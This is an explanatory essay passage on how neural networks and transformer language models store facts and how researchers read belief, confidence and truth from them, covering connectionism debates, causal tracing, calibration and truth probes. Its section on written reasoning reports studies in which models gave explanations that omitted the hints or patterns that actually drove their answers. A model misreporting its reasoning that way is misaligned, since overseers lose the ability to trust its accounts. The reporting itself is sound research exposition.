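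According to *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, Stich's (1994) review of Clark's book *Associative Engines*, Clark later denied that people must think of beliefs as straightforward causes. He also required that anyone who has a concept be able to judge that they once misapplied it. Stich was fairly sure that his cat could not do this, which would mean that the cat had no beliefs, a conclusion he knew his family would strongly reject. He also thought that philosophers, himself included, should stop guessing what ordinary people assume about beliefs and run experiments to find out.

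### How much folk psychology assumes

Egan accepts that beliefs are internal causes and that something like propositional modularity is part of folk psychology. But she denies that a representation must correspond to a separate part of the network to have a causal role. A state can be distinct in one science and have no neat counterpart in a more basic one. For example, geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia. A biochemist may find nothing theoretically special about the complex structure that realises the gene, but that doesn't show that the gene has no effect.

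On Egan's minimalist view, folk psychology includes no claim about how the brain realises beliefs. By about the age of six, children can competently explain people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires, but there is no evidence that they have views about what internal structure a belief requires. Egan's view does require that the causes of a believer's behaviour lie inside it, so a robot whose speech and movements Martians controlled from a distance would not have the beliefs it seemed to express.

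In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan turns the point into a dilemma. If people assume only that *something* in the head realises separate, active beliefs, connectionist discoveries can hardly refute that assumption. If they assume sentence-like structures with parts, connectionism could refute it, but philosophers have not shown that ordinary people assume this. Clark takes a similar position in *Dealing in Futures*, where he expects science to adopt unfamiliar kinds of inner representation but denies that this counts against folk psychology. Someone who accepts this can concede that nobody can find symbols in Network A and still treat the network as an addition to belief-based explanations.

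Stich himself soon came to doubt that the original conclusion was either true or false. In *Do True Believers Exist?* he points out that a theory can be badly wrong about something that exists. Showing that people are wrong about beliefs therefore doesn't show that there are none, unless one adds a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If a word refers only to things that fit nearly everything people say about them, a few mistakes are enough to imply that almost anything doesn't exist. If it refers to whatever originally gave rise to its use, it is hard to deny the existence of even phlogiston, because the chemists who thought this substance escaped from burning things might have been talking about oxygen. Stich suspects that our intuitions about reference don't settle the matter when a theory turns out to be seriously wrong.

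Egan's reply makes it hard to conclude that a network has no beliefs just because its storage is distributed. It is much less help to an auditor, who may be right to say that a network believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and still not know how to locate that belief, check its support or remove it. Symbolic systems have a milder form of this problem with beliefs that have no entry of their own. Egan notes that nobody has explained how such a belief comes to affect their reasoning.

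### Thoughts with parts

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thoughts have parts that can be recombined, and that connectionist networks do not explain this. Anyone who can think that the tower is bigger than the bridge can also think that the bridge is bigger than the tower. The two called this systematicity. A symbolic system has it because both thoughts use the same symbols in different positions.

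A network could have a unit for "the tower is bigger than the bridge" but none for "the bridge is bigger than the tower". A modeller can give the units labels that look like sentences, but the labels don't affect the processing. Using separate units for "tower", "bridge" and "bigger" instead wouldn't distinguish the two propositions, because both would activate the same three units.

Corbí reconstructs the conclusion as follows. Thoughts are systematic only if they have constituents, meaningful parts that together determine the meaning of the whole. A network's states have parts, but these are not constituents. A network therefore does not describe thinking itself, and can at most be the machinery on which a symbolic system runs.

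Corbí's reply starts from Fodor and Pylyshyn's concession that a network can run a symbolic system. If it can, then states with constituents can arise from states without them. Thoughts might then arise from the network without a layer of inner sentences in between. This possibility weakens the main argument for inner sentences, which was that nothing else could explain systematic thought.

Clark suggested that people may partly *learn* to think systematically, for example by learning a public language, though he admitted that this was still only a possibility. He also pointed out that symbolic systems face an equally serious problem. Fodor himself stressed that what a person should believe can depend on anything else they know, and that nobody understood how a symbolic system could take all of it into account. Networks are good at weighing many constraints at once. Clark therefore thought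 that neither side's unsolved problem showed the other side was right.

The most direct response was to build networks that represent structure. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, point to many such attempts and conclude that structured representation cannot be the main disagreement between the two sides.

### "The tower is in Paris" as a tensor product

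Paul Smolensky developed one of the best-known methods. He represents a proposition by its roles and by the things that fill them. In "the tower is in Paris", the tower fills the role of the thing located and Paris fills the role of the place. The network multiplies each filler by its role, which is called a tensor product, and adds the results:

*M* = *tower* ⊗ *thing* + *Paris* ⊗ *place*

For two column vectors, ⊗ is the same operation as *vk*ᵀ in the associative memory, with fillers as values and roles as keys. But *M* is a pattern of activation that represents one proposition, whereas *W* is a set of weights that stores several facts.

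Let *tower* be (0, 2) and *Paris* (1, 1), as before. Let *thing* be (0.6, 0.8) and *place* (0.8, −0.6), which do not overlap. With the relation "is in" fixed, the two possible propositions are:

```
The tower is in Paris      Paris is in the tower
   0.8   −0.6                 0.6    0.8
   2.0    1.0                 2.2   −0.4
```

If the network had simply added the two fillers, both propositions would have given (1, 3). Their tensor products differ, and the network can recover the parts from them. Multiplying the left-hand table by *thing* gives (0, 2), which is the tower, and multiplying it by *place* gives (1, 1), which is Paris.

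With longer role patterns, a designer could add a third role for the source and fill it with "guidebook". A whole proposition can also be a filler, so the network could represent Marco's belief that the tower is in Rome without representing the tower as being in Rome. Patterns of activation can therefore serve the same purpose as the marks that Cyc attaches to its assertions. Like "known" and "rumour" in a symbolic program, these patterns would matter only if later processing used them.

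However, nesting propositions takes many more numbers. If a filler has 100 numbers and a role has 10, their product has 1,000. Using that product as a filler in another proposition takes 10,000, and each further level multiplies the total by ten.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the network doesn't actually contain the parts. The written sentence "the tower is in Paris" contains the word "Paris", but when a network has the activations in the left-hand table, no group of units has the pattern (1, 1) for Paris. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that parts absent from the network can't cause anything in it, so they can't explain why thought is systematic.

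In this example, the objection is too strong. If the next layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, its response to *M* is its response to *tower* ⊗ *thing* plus its response to *Paris* ⊗ *place*. Replacing Paris with Rome changes only the second response. So each part has a definite effect on the next layer, even though no units are reserved for it. If the layer then applies a more complicated function to the total, the effects no longer separate so neatly.

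Tensor products can implement symbols or replace them, depending on how the network uses the products. If the roles do not overlap and later steps only extract fillers and put them in new roles, a symbolic program can describe every step exactly. Fodor and Pylyshyn could then fairly call the network an implementation of a symbolic system, and an auditor who knew the roles could read its propositions almost as easily as a list of sentences.

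If the roles overlap, the symbolic description is only approximate. Suppose *place* is (1, 0), so that its overlap with *thing* is 0.6. If we now ask for the located thing, we get (0.6, 2.6), the tower with a trace of Paris mixed in. Describing this result as "tower" omits the trace, which can affect what the network does next. This is closer to Smolensky's own view. He compared symbolic models to classical mechanics and connectionist models to quantum mechanics, which classical mechanics often approximates well.

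Smolensky chose the roles and fillers himself, so his construction shows only that a network can represent a proposition with recoverable parts. Hinton's network learned its patterns from facts, but its task was to complete those facts, which it could do without forming a pattern for a whole proposition.

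## How a language model stores and retrieves a fact

Hinton's network learned from 100 facts, all in the same three-part form, whereas a language model learns from ordinary text, which mixes facts with opinions, fiction and advertising. A language model may also have billions of weights. Nearly all language models today are transformers, a design Google researchers published in 2017. Researchers can record every activation in a transformer while it completes a sentence, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. These experiments give a fairly detailed picture of how a model retrieves the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, though later results have complicated that picture.

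### From the prompt to "Paris"

When a model receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", it first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so "Eiffel" might become "E", "iff" and "el". It then replaces each token with a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that researchers have often used to study how models store and retrieve facts, has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights.

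Each layer has two parts. The attention part lets each position take in information from earlier positions. At "Tower", it can bring in the pieces of "Eiffel", so that the vector comes to represent one particular landmark. Attention consists of several heads, and each head has its own weights, which determine how much it takes from each earlier token and what it copies. The feed-forward part, often called an MLP, then processes the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vector:

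new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token, "of", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If "Paris" gets the highest probability, the model has recalled the fact.

Information flows only from left to right, so the vector at "Tower" can't reflect the later words "is in the city of". The model could therefore retrieve many facts about the tower at that position and select one afterwards, or it could pass on the tower's identity and look up the city at the end of the prompt. Researchers have found some of both, but in the models they have studied most closely, much of the computation happens at "Tower".

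### Feed-forward layers as memories

About two-thirds of a typical transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that such a layer has nearly the same form as a memory with keys and values. If the layer receives a vector *x*, its output is

FF(*x*) = *f*(*x*·*k*₁) *v*₁ + *f*(*x*·*k*₂) *v*₂ + …

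Each term belongs to one unit, or neuron. The neuron's key *k* determines which inputs activate it, and an active neuron adds its value *v* to the output. The function *f* replaces negative numbers with zero. Without *f*, the sum would be the associative memory that linked the Eiffel Tower to Paris.

The function *f* can prevent interference. In the associative memory, the keys of the Tokyo Tower and the Tokyo Skytree each overlapped with the Eiffel Tower's key by 0.6, and together they pulled the answer to Tokyo. Suppose a feed-forward layer has one neuron for each of the three facts, and each neuron subtracts a learned threshold of 0.6 before applying *f*. For the Eiffel Tower, this gives:

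```
neuron           key · input   minus 0.6   after f   value
Eiffel Tower         1.0          0.4        0.4     (1,  1)  Paris
Tokyo Tower          0.6          0.0        0.0     (1, −1)  Tokyo
Tokyo Skytree        0.6          0.0        0.0     (1, −1)  Tokyo
```

The output is (0.4, 0.4), which points in the direction of Paris and has no Tokyo component. If real models stored each fact in its own neuron like this, their weights would be almost as easy to read as a list of sentences.

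Geva and colleagues studied what neurons respond to in a real model, which had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each and was trained on Wikipedia articles. They sampled 160 neurons, found the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. In the lower layers, the patterns were mostly superficial, such as fragments ending in the word "substitutes". Neurons in the upper layers responded more to meaning, such as whether the text was about television shows. These text patterns are much broader than a proposition like "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

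The values also gave some information about the next token. In the upper layers, the token that a neuron's value favoured most was the actual next token in that neuron's strongest example up to 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.0004 per cent by chance. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons. The layer sums their contributions, and in at least 68 per cent of cases its top prediction was not the top prediction of any single neuron.

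### The dispute over knowledge neurons

In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues introduced the term "knowledge neuron". They claimed that the keys and values store facts as well as simple patterns, and that researchers can find the neurons that express a given fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada.

Niu and colleagues disputed this in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They found that methods for editing a model's facts can also change its grammar, such as whether it puts "this" or "these" before a noun. If changing a few neurons can have either effect, successfully changing a fact doesn't show that those neurons specialise in facts. They may only hold patterns that make certain words more likely.

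Most predictions come from many neurons at once, which supports the critics. Superposition is another difficulty, because models represent far more features than they have neurons, so each feature is spread over several neurons and each neuron contributes to several features. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) still describes factual recall as one of the two jobs of feed-forward layers. The other is combining features, as when a layer forms one feature for a person from the two parts of the name. This account can be correct even if no single neuron holds a fact, because it treats a feature as a direction in activation space.

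Some researchers nevertheless think neurons are a reasonable place to look for stored facts. The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder, an extra network trained to break activations down into more interpretable features. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the model's own keys and values do almost as well. But even an interpretable feature, such as "French landmarks", is not a proposition.

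### Causal tracing

A neuron may respond to the Eiffel Tower without affecting the answer "Paris". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, therefore developed causal tracing, which measures the effect of particular activations. It runs the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save all the activations.
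2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "Eiffel Tower", so the probability of "Paris" falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put one saved activation back, such as the vector at "Tower" after layer 15, and let the model compute the rest.

Suppose the probability of "Paris" is 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 in the restored run. The noise then has a total effect of 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. The restored activation has an indirect effect of 0.45 − 0.10 = 0.35, so restoring it recovers half of the lost probability.

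Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token in a middle layer recovered up to 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Activations near the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, because the model computes its answer from them. Restoring only the output of a feed-forward layer at the subject's last token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

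A restored vector might merely identify the subject, so that later layers can find the city. To test this, the researchers restored a vector while keeping the later feed-forward layers at that position in their corrupted state. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but vectors from higher layers mostly kept theirs. This suggests that the early vectors identify the tower and that the feed-forward layers in the middle add what the model has learned about it. Meng and colleagues proposed that attention in the upper layers then copies this information to the end of the prompt. (Whether tracing also shows where to edit a fact is a separate question.)

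The pattern doesn't hold for every transformer. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models, with 100 correctly recalled facts for each. The GPT and LLaMA models matched the earlier findings, but in Qwen and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers mattered more than the feed-forward layers. The evidence for this exception therefore comes from one family of models. Restoring early attention had a large effect in these models, but corrupting it initially made little difference. Choe and colleagues concluded that their corruption had been too weak. When they used a stronger method, setting the outputs to zero, the results again pointed to attention.

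### Selecting one attribute

By the middle layers, the vector at "Tower" may contain information about Paris, iron and tourism, but only the city is needed to complete the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how the model selects the right attribute. They blocked attention from the last token to different parts of the prompt in GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-weight GPT-J, using about 1,200 facts for each model.

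Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. Information about the relation, such as "is in the city of", therefore reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject.

The researchers examined what the subject's vector contained by treating it as a final vector and reading off the 50 most probable tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88 per cent, compared with less than 30 per cent for attention. The researchers called this gradual addition of information to the vector "subject enrichment".

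The enriched vector resembles a collection of associations more than a list of facts. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". This readout does not distinguish a country he governed from one that often appears in similar texts.

Attention heads usually select the answer. In 68.2 per cent of the prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last token pointed most strongly to the word the model then predicted. Before this step, that word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads did much more than copy the top association. In 30 to 39 per cent of these cases, depending on the model, a head's weights also linked the subject directly to the answer. Attention weights can therefore store part of a fact, even in models where the feed-forward layers do most of the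 enrichment.

### Several routes to the same answer

More recent models retrieve facts in ways that are harder to summarise. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers a model needs to retrieve a fact. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

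The researchers first looked for the earliest layer after which the vector at "Merkel" needed no more processing for the model to answer "German". On average, this was around layer 5 of 32 in LLaMA and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. They then tried to skip some of the earlier layers by feeding those layers activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the skipped layers to process Merkel's name. The remaining layers formed a path in which every layer was necessary. The average path had about 6 steps in LLaMA and 8 in Qwen, counting the initial vector as one. A third of the paths in LLaMA and more than three-quarters of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

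For more than 80 per cent of the facts, the researchers also found a second path, which was usually longer and went through deeper layers. In about a third of cases, they could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. They did not test every combination of layers, so there may be more paths. But they found these alternatives by interfering with the model, and it is unclear whether the model uses them without that interference.

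Hochman and colleagues conclude that it is misleading to think of a fact as stored in one feed-forward layer. This corrects the popular view, but it applies less to Meng and colleagues, who had already proposed that information accumulates over several middle layers.

### Relations that act like linear maps

The step from subject to answer is simpler for some relations than for others. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether one linear formula can replace everything that a model does after it has enriched the subject. If *s* is the subject's vector in a middle layer, the formula for the final vector *o* is

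*o* ≈ *β**Ws* + *b*

The table *W* and the vector *b* are the same for every subject of a given relation. To find them, the researchers measured how small changes in *s* affected the model's final vector, and averaged the results over eight examples. *W* alone underestimates these effects, and the number *β* corrects for this. For the relation "plays the instrument", the same formula should turn the vector for Miles Davis into one for "trumpet" and the vector for the tuba player Carol Jantsch into one for "tuba". *W* represents only the relation here, whereas in the associative memory it contained the facts themselves, so the information about each musician has to be in *s*.

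Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. For 48 per cent of the relations, the formula matched the full model's answers for most subjects. The formula failed badly when the answers were names of people or companies. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method matched its answers more than 6 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that there are too many possible names for a model to encode them linearly in a single layer.

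The difference persists in newer models. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found that in OLMo-3-7B the formula matched the model for 87.5 per cent of countries' capitals but only 7.5 per cent of people's fathers. They think this depends largely on how strongly the subject alone leads the model to predict the answer. To test this, they gave the model a neutral phrase such as "France is known for", which names no relation. They checked how highly the model's predictions for what comes next ranked the answer it gives when asked about the relation, whether or not that answer is correct. These rankings predicted fairly well which relations would be linear, with a correlation of about 0.74 over 28 relations. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

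Some of the successes are less impressive than they look. The tests check only the first token of an answer, and for 54 of 91 people the model's answer to where they studied began with "University". A formula can get this right without any information about which university it was. Names can also be ambiguous. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top association was the start of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm named Thommessen is known for its work in that area. Rohweder and colleagues therefore want tests that score complete answers and check which person the model has identified.

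Linear formulas can also recover a fact when the model's answer is wrong. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then asked it to complete the sentence a third time. Across nearly 12,000 prompts, the model's top answer was correct only 2 per cent of the time. Applying the relation's formula to the subject's vector gave the correct answer in 54 per cent of cases. The vector for England could still encode "London" even when the model answered "Oslo".

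### How much a model can store

To measure a model's capacity, researchers need to know exactly how much information its training data contains. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li therefore generated short biographies of invented people. Each person's university, for example, is one of 300 equally likely options, so it contributes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of data, puts the total at about 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name.

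When training included each fact 1,000 times, the best models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments stored at least 2 bits per weight. At that rate, a model would need about 24 million weights to store the biographies of a million people, again without their names. A later paper in the same series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), uses only 100 repetitions to compare designs. It notes that earlier experiments found that the format of the knowledge had little effect.

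In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues estimated a higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-type models. They trained models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising some of them. When they trained models on ordinary text, memorisation grew until the capacity was full. The models then memorised less about individual texts and began to generalise.

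The two estimates don't necessarily conflict, because one covers facts the model can reliably reproduce and the other covers everything it has memorised about its data. Both come from fairly small models and controlled data, so they are only a rough guide to what a commercial model has learned from the web. Neither estimate shows where a fact is stored. At 2 bits per weight, recording which university someone attended takes the capacity of about four weights, but the fact need not be stored in four particular weights.

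### The reversal curse

A symbolic system can use the single entry *at(EiffelTower, Paris)* to answer both "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "What is in Paris?". In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that language models often can't do this with facts learned in training, a failure they called the reversal curse. A model that has learned "A is B" may be unable to answer a question about B whose answer is A. For instance, it might correctly name a celebrity's mother but fail to name the celebrity when given the mother's name. If "A is B" is in the prompt, models can usually work out the reverse.

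*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains how ordinary training contributes to the reversal curse. The model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so the sentence "A is B" trains it to predict B after A, but does not directly train it to predict A after B.

The reverse information can still be in the weights. In the associative memory with two facts, the rows of the table were (1.4, 0.2) and (−0.2, 1.4). If we multiply the table in the opposite direction by the pattern for Paris, (1, 1), we get (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the key for the Eiffel Tower. But the network can only multiply from keys to values, so it needs a second entry with Paris as the key.

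The reversal curse was still a research problem in 2026. Ways to reduce it included training models on reversed text and training them to fill in words hidden anywhere in a sentence, as is done with masked diffusion models. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes a remedy for models that predict text from left to right.

A model that gets better at answering reversed questions may still store the two directions of a fact separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared several training methods on four sets of reversal tests and found that they worked only if training explicitly required the model to predict A as well as B. The two directions looked more like separate entries inside the models than one shared fact. Ordinary text often states a famous fact in both directions, such as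 that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that Paris has the Eiffel Tower. A less famous fact may appear in only one.

### How far a fact is a separate item

A fact in a language model is less separate than a sentence in Cyc, because the model stores it in many weights that other facts also use, often across several layers. It can also be less unified, since the model may need to store a single proposition once for each direction, from subject to object and from object to subject. Researchers can still follow information about the Eiffel Tower from layer to layer and measure how much each step contributes to the answer "Paris". For some relations, they can also calculate the answer from the subject's vector with a simple formula. This is more than Ramsey, Stich and Garon expected when they argued that it makes no sense to ask whether a distributed network used a particular belief.

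Backup paths make these measurements harder to interpret. If researchers disable a layer and the model still answers "Paris", the layer may have done nothing, or another path may have taken over. Stich raised the same problem for Clark's test of which beliefs cause an action. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by recording the activations in a normal run and comparing them with those in a disturbed run. The recording shows which activations led to an answer, but one activation can carry many facts.

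These experiments also provide little evidence about epistemic status. Most of them include only facts that the model already gets right, so they can't show whether it stores a well-supported fact differently from a rumour or a line from a novel. The Oslo prompts are an exception, because they contain a false statement that contradicts a true one in the weights. Even there, the formula recovers only the word "London" and doesn't show why the model should prefer it to "Oslo".

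## Reading belief and epistemic status from a language model

Proponents of explicit statements argue that a neural network has no entry where someone could look up the epistemic status it gives a proposition. Researchers have therefore tried to measure that status by asking a language model how sure it is, comparing its repeated answers to the same question, or examining its activations while it processes a sentence. They can fairly easily find a number that varies with doubt or falsehood, but it is much harder to show that the number doesn't track something that often accompanies them, such as an unfamiliar name.

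### Stated confidence and calibration

A model can attach a percentage to its answer, or researchers can use the probability it gives to the answer's tokens. Either number is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right: of all the answers with a confidence of 80 per cent, about 80 per cent should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

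ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) · |*acc*ᵢ − *conf*ᵢ|

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i*, *N* the total number, *acc*ᵢ the share of correct answers in the group and *conf*ᵢ its average confidence. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90 per cent confidence and gets 45 of them right (75 per cent). It gives another 40 with 60 per cent confidence and gets 24 right (60 per cent). The error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

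Token probabilities can be very well calibrated, as Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 for large models answering multiple-choice questions. But the later training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant can make calibration worse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that such training raised GPT-4's calibration error on a set of exam questions from 0.007 to 0.074. The percentages that chat models state in their answers are sometimes better calibrated than their token probabilities, but Miao Xiong and colleagues found that the stated percentages were mostly round figures between 80 and 100 per cent, and usually too high.

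Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that an auditor can use a model's confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that gives every answer 70 per cent confidence and gets 70 per cent of them right has a calibration error of zero, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

Internal and stated confidence can also differ by design. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, imagines a program that stores a probability of 0.96 that Quentin will make a new movie. Because the program states anything above 0.95 as a plain sentence, it tells the user "Quentin will make a new movie". The stored number suggests uncertainty, but the program's behaviour does not. Rosa prefers to say that such a program isn't uncertain, because uncertainty should lead a speaker to hedge. An auditor has a reason to describe the stored number and the behaviour separately, since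 an audit should find probabilities that the output doesn't show.

### Written reasoning

Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If these steps accurately described how the model reached its answer, they would be much like the traces that Cyc returns. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the steps are already in sentences, so nobody has to decode them. His main worry is that they can misdescribe the internal process or leave out important parts of it.

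Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation of its answer can leave out what influenced it. They gave models a prompt with several solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that did not mention the pattern. Researchers at Anthropic tested newer reasoning models in 2025 by adding hints to the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned it in its reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

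A model's written steps are better evidence of how it reached an answer when it couldn't have reached the answer without them. In a long calculation, for example, the model has to read its earlier results to continue. But it can say where the Eiffel Tower is without writing any steps, so its explanation of that answer may be plausible text that doesn't describe how it produced the answer.

### Semantic entropy

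A model that doesn't know an answer often gives a different one each time. Simply counting different answers would be misleading, though, because "Paris", "It's in Paris" and "the French capital" all place the tower in the same city. In 2024 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a test of semantic entropy, a measure that deals with this in three steps:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
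2. A language model compares the answers in pairs and groups together those that imply each other.
3. The researchers calculate the entropy of the groups, *H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*), where *p*(*c*) is the share of answers in group *c*.

If all ten answers about the Eiffel Tower mean Paris, there is one group and the entropy is zero. If five answers about a little-known tower are Lyon, three are Marseille and two are Nice, the entropy is 0.50 + 0.52 + 0.46 ≈ 1.5 bits. Farquhar and colleagues averaged their results over 30 combinations of models and tasks. When a right answer and a wrong answer are picked at random, semantic entropy is higher for the wrong one about 79 per cent of the time. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, is higher for the wrong one about 69 per cent of the time.

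Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes consistently. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sampled answer, which makes the entropy zero. Zero is a reasonable result for a measure of the model's uncertainty, but it will mislead someone who wants to know whether the answer is true.

### Training a truth probe

A language model's activations may carry information that does not appear in its answer. Researchers look for this information by training a probe on the activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe how Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes could then predict from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per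 cent. When Li and colleagues changed the activations to encode a different board, the model made moves that suited the altered board.

The two halves of this experiment match two conditions that Chalmers finds in most theories of mental representation. A state should carry information about what it represents, and the system should use the state accordingly. A probe alone tests only the first condition.

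For truth, a simple probe calculates

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*)

where *h* is the activation vector at the end of a statement, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The usual method is to train the probe on statements that people have labelled true or false. It may then learn what people would call true, which differs from what the model treats as true wherever the two disagree.

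In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether. They took a question, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and made one version that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". They subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not simply detect the last word. The probe gives the two versions the values *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, and training makes this loss as small as possible:

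loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two values add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement.

```
                      p⁺     p⁻     consistency   second term   loss
one clearly true      0.9    0.2    0.01          0.04          0.05
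no decision           0.5    0.5    0.00          0.25          0.25
both accepted         0.9    0.9    0.64          0.81          1.45
```

The method doesn't show which end of the scale means "true", because a probe that reverses every answer can do just as well. Across six models and ten question sets, the method was on average about four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when Burns and colleagues used prompts that led a model to give wrong answers. Similarly, in the Oslo experiment, a formula recovered "London" from the activations although the model had answered "Oslo".

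Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) returned to labelled statements but used very simple ones, such as that a certain city is in a certain country. They averaged the activations for the true statements and for the false ones, and used the difference between the averages as a direction for truth. Probes based on it often worked on other subjects, such as translations and comparisons of numbers. To test whether the model used the direction, they added it to the activations for a false statement, which made the model more likely to label the statement true. Subtracting it had the opposite effect. To check that the direction did not simply represent probable text, they included negated statements, among which the true ones are often less probable than the false ones.

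### Failures of truth probes

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested labelled probes and the method of Burns and colleagues, which uses no labels. They trained probes on ordinary statements, then tested them on the same kinds of statements with "not" added, and accuracy fell to around chance. The unlabelled method often achieved a low loss but still classified statements poorly.

Later work by Lennart Bürger and colleagues (2024) suggests a reason for the trouble with "not". They found one direction in the activations that separates true from false statements in general, and another that reverses when a statement contains a negation. In a simplified form:

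```

general    reversing
The tower is in Paris.        true          +1          +1
The tower is in Rome.         false         −1          −1
The tower is not in Rome.     true          +1          −1
The tower is not in Paris.    false         −1          +1
```

A probe trained only on the first two lines can classify them correctly by adding the two numbers, which gives +2 and −2. For both statements with "not", the sum is 0, so it can't separate true from false. This failure could be fixed only because somebody thought to test negation. Once Bürger and colleagues included negated statements in training, they could isolate the general direction, and their classifier was about 94 per cent accurate on simple statements.

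A deeper problem with the unlabelled method is that a probe can satisfy the consistency loss by tracking many properties other than truth that a statement has and its negation lacks, such as being what most people believe. A group at Google DeepMind, again with Farquhar, demonstrated this in 2023 by adding the opinion of a fictional person named Alice to each prompt. The probe often learned to predict Alice's opinion, which makes it unreliable for distinguishing a fact from a report.

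Herrmann and Levinstein therefore proposed four standards for calling an internal state a representation of belief:

- Accuracy: it should be right about things the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: it should respect logic, so that a high value for "the tower is in Paris" comes with a low value for "the tower is not in Paris".
- Uniformity: the same representation should work for towers, chemistry and football.
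- Use: the model's behaviour should depend on it.

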